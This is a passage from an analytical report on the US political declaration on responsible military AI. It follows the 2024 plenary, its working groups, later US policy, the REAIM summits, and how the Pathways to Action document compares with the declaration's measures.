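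Some campaigners want to move the negotiations out of Geneva. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the UN, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons came out of the General Assembly. Either route would avoid the consensus rule, but the leading military powers, whose weapons are the main reason for wanting a treaty, probably wouldn't join.

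### Was the declaration meant to undermine a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a ban, saw the declaration as a threat to a binding treaty from the start. One of its officials called the February text "an attempt to radically undermine global effort towards establishing a new Treaty." The fear is understandable because a voluntary code that rests on existing law implies that existing law is good enough, which is the point the two sides in Geneva dispute. A government under pressure at home to do something about killer robots could also point to its endorsement as evidence that it had acted.

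The State Department official told Breaking Defense that the United States was not trying to bypass or undermine the Geneva talks, and that disagreement there should not prevent progress elsewhere. The November text commits endorsing states to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora." The official also pointed to the declaration's breadth. It covers intelligence systems that help choose targets, such as the American Project Maven and the Israeli Gospel, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover as long as a human approves each strike.

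The declaration's breadth doesn't answer the charge, since a document that also covers payroll can still reduce pressure for a treaty on weapons. Evidence about motive would have to come from internal papers or from instructions to American diplomats. The public evidence is mixed. As early as 2021, the United States recommended a voluntary code of conduct in Geneva, so the declaration continued an existing policy of offering a non-binding alternative to a treaty. But in 2024, with the declaration in place, it voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that set up extra consultations in New York. It also did not need the declaration to block a treaty in Geneva, where the consensus rule already allowed it to do so.

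Some governments that endorsed the declaration still pressed for new rules. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 states that were ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the group's draft. Eighteen of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, were on the declaration's November 2023 list of endorsers, and New Zealand and the Dominican Republic had joined later. Austria, another early endorser, has sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it also hosted a conference on the weapons that drew representatives of 144 countries.

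The comparison is limited because the 42 states did not say whether the instrument should be legally binding, and nobody knows what they would have done without the declaration. Harm could also be less visible. A 2025 report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recorded the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment the discussion and weaken more inclusive efforts. If the declaration did damage the treaty campaign, it most likely did so by influencing undecided governments that might otherwise have backed a move out of Geneva. Showing this would require ministers or diplomats from those countries to cite the declaration as their reason for holding back.

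### The 2026 deadline

In July 2023 Guterres called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate the others. He repeated the call a year later and added that using such weapons against people crossed a moral line. The expert group's mandate also ran out in 2026, so the decision fell to the convention's Review Conference that November.

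The preparations went better than many had expected. In September all 128 member states accepted a document that could lead to future rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). But the conference itself began with a dispute over observers' rights that held up the proceedings. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) blamed Moscow for the delay.

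The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two accounts of it. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a "significant step forward" because states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. The Swiss broadcaster swissinfo reported a minimal consensus because states had not agreed to negotiate a binding ban. Both accounts are accurate, since states will now write a text but have not yet agreed that it will be a treaty.

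The United States was among the states that opposed a mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign called the result the lowest common denominator, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate. Drafting is only about to start, so Guterres's deadline is out of reach.

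Horowitz had warned in February 2026 that UN negotiations on binding rules risked "becoming increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" as armed forces adopted AI. Hiebert, who quotes him, shares this worry but argues that middle powers should agree on a code of conduct for autonomous weapons now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. The Geneva compromise keeps the United States and Russia in the negotiations but leaves them able to block whatever the drafters produce.

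## The 2024 plenary, the working groups and what followed

The first plenary took place on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, just outside Washington. The State Department organized it with the Pentagon. The university's report, *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*, gives a total of 161 representatives, some of them online, from 60 countries. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* lists 46 endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 observers that had not endorsed the declaration. Eight of the 54 endorsing states did not attend. Neither account mentions Horowitz, who had disclosed the plan for the meeting in January.

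### Two days in Maryland

The delegates were military officers and civilian officials. A State Department official told Breaking Defense beforehand that organizing the meeting had already been useful, because each government had to work out who should represent it and which of its agencies dealt with military AI. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described the policies they were developing to carry out the declaration. Delegates returned several times to unintended bias because, according to the University of Maryland, flawed data can lead to discrimination in any organization, but in a military one it can also lead software to misidentify civilians, who may then die.

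The Pentagon's AI office presented its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online materials it had published in November 2023 to help officials apply the department's AI principles to projects. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, walked delegates through it and answered questions. Days later he told an industry panel that allies had welcomed the decision to share so much of it, though he was describing the reception of his own work. He said the hard part was getting from principles to "processes, benchmarks, test, evaluation, metrics" that show whether an organization is following them. The declaration has none of these, so the toolkit was probably the most practical item on the agenda. It is unclear whether any of the visiting governments went on to use it.

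Journalists and campaigners could not attend. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened the meeting, told Breaking Defense that REAIM already included activists and other non-government groups, and that governments also needed somewhere to discuss among themselves the problems they were having with military AI. This is reasonable, since a defense ministry is unlikely to describe a failed test in front of reporters or the company that sold it the software. But because the meeting was closed, outsiders cannot tell how frank the discussion was or what the delegates learned.

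Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Fox News that the meeting was "about information sharing not policymaking" and that the countries with the most worrying military AI were absent. The organizers would have accepted the first point, because they wanted to build "practical capacity" and left policy to each government. Sharing information could still help a country without a policy on military AI if the exchanges continued after the meeting.

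### The three working groups

The plenary set up three working groups and chose five countries to lead them for a year. Their subjects match nine of the declaration's ten measures:

- *Assurance*, led by the United States and Bahrain, took well-defined uses (measure H), testing (I) and safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off (J).
- *Accountability*, led by Canada and Portugal, took appropriate care by personnel (E), auditable records (F) and training (G).
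- *Oversight*, led by Austria alone, took legal reviews (B), supervision by senior officials (C) and unintended bias (D).

No group took measure A, under which states adopt and implement the principles as a whole.

Madeline Mortelmans, the Pentagon official who closed the plenary, said the United States chose assurance because it had a "particular comparative advantage" in the technical subjects.

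Austria was a surprising choice to lead a working group, because it also leads the effort at the UN to regulate autonomous weapons. Its acceptance of the role suggests that at least one prominent supporter of a treaty did not consider the declaration a rival. In *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), an interview by Kimball and Giacomo for the Arms Control Association's magazine, Stewart said that a binding agreement could come "eventually," but that AI was changing too fast to fix in law and had no agreed definition. She also mentioned that states can update the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of substances, which rather weakens her argument about the pace of change.

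Palayer and Bruun list three tasks for the working groups: technical exchanges, sharing best practices and developing technical standards. The groups' leaders were to collect other governments' views and report to a second plenary in 2025. The State Department wanted to hold plenaries every year indefinitely, each in a different endorsing state, with workshops and wargames in between.

Paul Dean, another senior arms control official, told journalists that spring that the plenary had charted "an ambitious work plan," according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). The plan is not public. Dean also said the effort was "normative in nature" and did not aim to build any specific technical capacity, which is hard to reconcile with developing technical standards. An assurance group that avoided technical detail would have added little to the declaration's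 general norms.

### What the groups produced

The last activity on public record is an event at the UN on 29 October 2024 called "Delivering Concrete Solutions," which lasted a little over an hour. According to the description on UN Web TV, it would cover how endorsing states were working together through "expert-level exchanges, sharing best practices, and capacity-building activities." The description does not name a particular workshop, exercise or document.

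No public record shows that the second plenary took place. The 2025 SIPRI survey by Bruun and colleagues covers the talks in Geneva and New York and even the postponement of a REAIM summit. It mentions the declaration only as one of the initiatives listed in a report by the UN secretary-general. The survey would probably have mentioned a meeting of some fifty governments on military AI. There is also no public evidence that the working groups met after 2024, and they do not appear to have published any standards or guidance.

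The process may not have ended. No government has announced its closure, and officials, who met in private before, could still be exchanging documents. But under the original plan, plenaries would have been held in 2025 and 2026, and host governments usually publicize events of that size.

There is also little evidence about individual states. Each endorsing state promised to release "appropriate information" about how it was implementing the measures, but none appears to have published a measure-by-measure account. The closest thing to one was the national briefings at the plenary, which outsiders could not hear. In 2025, 31 states sent the UN secretary-general their views on military AI, but he had asked about opportunities and challenges, not progress under the declaration. The United States has published Directive 3000.09 and the Responsible AI Toolkit, but both came out before the plenary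 and came from the Pentagon's own program.

New institutions are not necessarily evidence of the declaration's influence either. France, an early endorser, created an agency for defense AI in 2024. In *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, a student report from Horowitz's center at the University of Pennsylvania, Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) write that the agency's purpose is to coordinate and accelerate the development of military AI. They trace it to a strategy that the French defense minister presented in 2019, four years before the declaration.

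### American policy since January 2025

The second Trump administration has not announced that it is leaving the declaration, and it has no obvious reason to object to the contents, since much of the text comes from the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, during Trump's first term. But the administration has shown much less interest in the diplomacy that was supposed to follow. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that "too many" international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values," as Grantland and colleagues recount. It wanted allies to use American AI and adopt American export controls, and it wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

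Besides opposing the resolution on military AI, the United States voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that December, which passed by 164 votes to 6. The United States had supported the previous year's version. Bruun and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the change of administration.

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the War Department, adopted an "AI-first" acceleration strategy in early 2026. According to Grantland and colleagues, the strategy includes AI for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution," along with AI agents for office work. In June, Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

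Faster adoption doesn't conflict with the declaration. The Biden administration also wanted speed, and no measure limits it. But program managers under pressure to deliver may shorten the tests and reviews in measures B, C and I, and the declaration's flexible wording does little to prevent this. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has shortened them.

The Pentagon has announced no change to Directive 3000.09. In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions of autonomous weapons needed an update, so they had probably not changed by then.

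The administration has been more willing to discuss military AI directly with China. On 20 November 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the nuclear understanding that Biden and Xi reached in 2024.

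The word "involved" is ambiguous. It could loosely cover a commander who approves targets without checking them. A strict reading would conflict with Directive 3000.09, which permits some autonomous weapons. Washington could say that a human is involved when a commander launches such a weapon, but then the agreement would rule out very little. The declaration is also vague, but it is more useful here because it addresses training for the people involved and testing of the systems they use.

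### From Seoul to A Coruña

The REAIM summits continued while public reports of the declaration's own meetings stopped. South Korea held the second summit in September 2024, with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. It produced a 20-point Blueprint for Action. Palayer and Bruun report that 63 states adopted it. The United States was among them. China, India and Israel attended but did not adopt it, and the organizers did not invite Russia.

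Like the declaration, the Blueprint covers more than weapons. It highlights AI that supports combat decisions, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. It also addresses the danger that AI could help spread weapons of mass destruction, which the declaration does not cover. Its points on implementation are mostly general principles, such as accountability, appropriate human involvement and the ability to explain a system's outputs.

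Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Thirty-five of the 85 states attending signed its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The main signatories ThePrint named were Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. All seven had also endorsed the American declaration, so some of its most important backers were still willing to sign voluntary rules after the United States had stopped doing so.

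*Pathways* is longer and more practical than the earlier REAIM texts, and most of the declaration's measures recur in it. The full document, published as REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, compares with them as follows:

| Measure in the declaration | Counterpart in *Pathways* | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopting the principles | A national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer | Suggests who should coordinate the work |
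| B. Lawful use | Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare | Asks for reviews directly, but for a narrower range of systems |
| C. Senior oversight | Clear chains of command | No mention of senior officials or high-consequence uses |
| D. Unintended bias | Bias as a challenge to recognize | No request to minimize it |
| E. Care by personnel | Human judgment that AI should support and not replace | Adds factors such as fatigue |
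| F. Auditable records | Audit trails and documentation | Adds incident reporting; does not restrict the audience to defense personnel |
| G. Training | Training for operators and the chain of command | Adds practice before operational use; omits automation bias |
| H. Well-defined uses | Defined uses for which a system has passed tests | Ties the approved use to the test results |
| I. Testing | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification | Adds certification where appropriate |
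| J. Detection and shutdown | Unexpected behavior as a risk to consider | Nothing on switching a system off |

The additions on incident reporting and investigations would help a ministry learn from a mistake such as an attack on a farmer's truck. The loss of measure J is harder to understand. *Pathways* warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for testing it, and mentions artificial superintelligence. If tests become less reliable, the ability to stop a system in the field becomes more important.

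Signing became less attractive for several reasons. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to join any agreement. Dutch defense minister Ruben Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma," in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves when their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies. If she is right, it would be harder to turn the declaration's principles into detailed standards. The number of signatories alone does not show which reason mattered most.

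### Could other countries take over?

Horowitz responded to the summit in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written with Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and his co-author on the West Point experiment. They argued that REAIM did not depend on the great powers, since the Netherlands and South Korea had created it, and that middle powers should lead it themselves. They wanted the organizers to keep inviting Washington and Beijing but not to worry about how much either took part.

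Horowitz and Kahn argue that militaries are already buying and using AI and need advice on doing so safely, while UN diplomats concentrate on restrictions. They see REAIM as a bridge between the two. They expect that without it, countries will field AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies" and learn little from one another. They also think it would be a mistake to wait for American policy to settle.

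They also suggested that REAIM absorb some of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the declaration. The past tense suggests that Horowitz and Kahn believed this work had stopped or at least shrunk. Horowitz had helped promote the declaration in office and would have good reason to follow its progress, but he had left the Pentagon in 2024. The article does not say when the work stopped or whether anyone formally ended it.

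In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, were less confident. By late February the number of signatories had risen only to 40, and no country had offered to host a fourth summit. They noted that *Pathways* left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission. Two of these would have created a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts to help countries build their capabilities. Harjani and Liu thought governments were wary of paying for new institutions.

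They agree with Horowitz and Kahn that middle powers could keep REAIM going, and that it should spend less effort on outcome documents and more on implementation, but they doubt whether enough governments care to do it. *Pathways* calls for regional centers of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs. These could take on the declaration's training and advice, but somebody would have to fund and staff them.

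The work on accountability and oversight would be easier to transfer, because Canada, Portugal and Austria already led those groups. Assurance would be harder. The United States led that group because of its technical expertise, and the toolkit's designers worked for the Pentagon. The new hosts would also have to decide who could attend. REAIM includes companies and campaigners, whereas American officials valued the plenary because governments could talk there alone. A closed session for defense ministries at each REAIM summit might preserve that privacy, if a country agrees to host the next summit.
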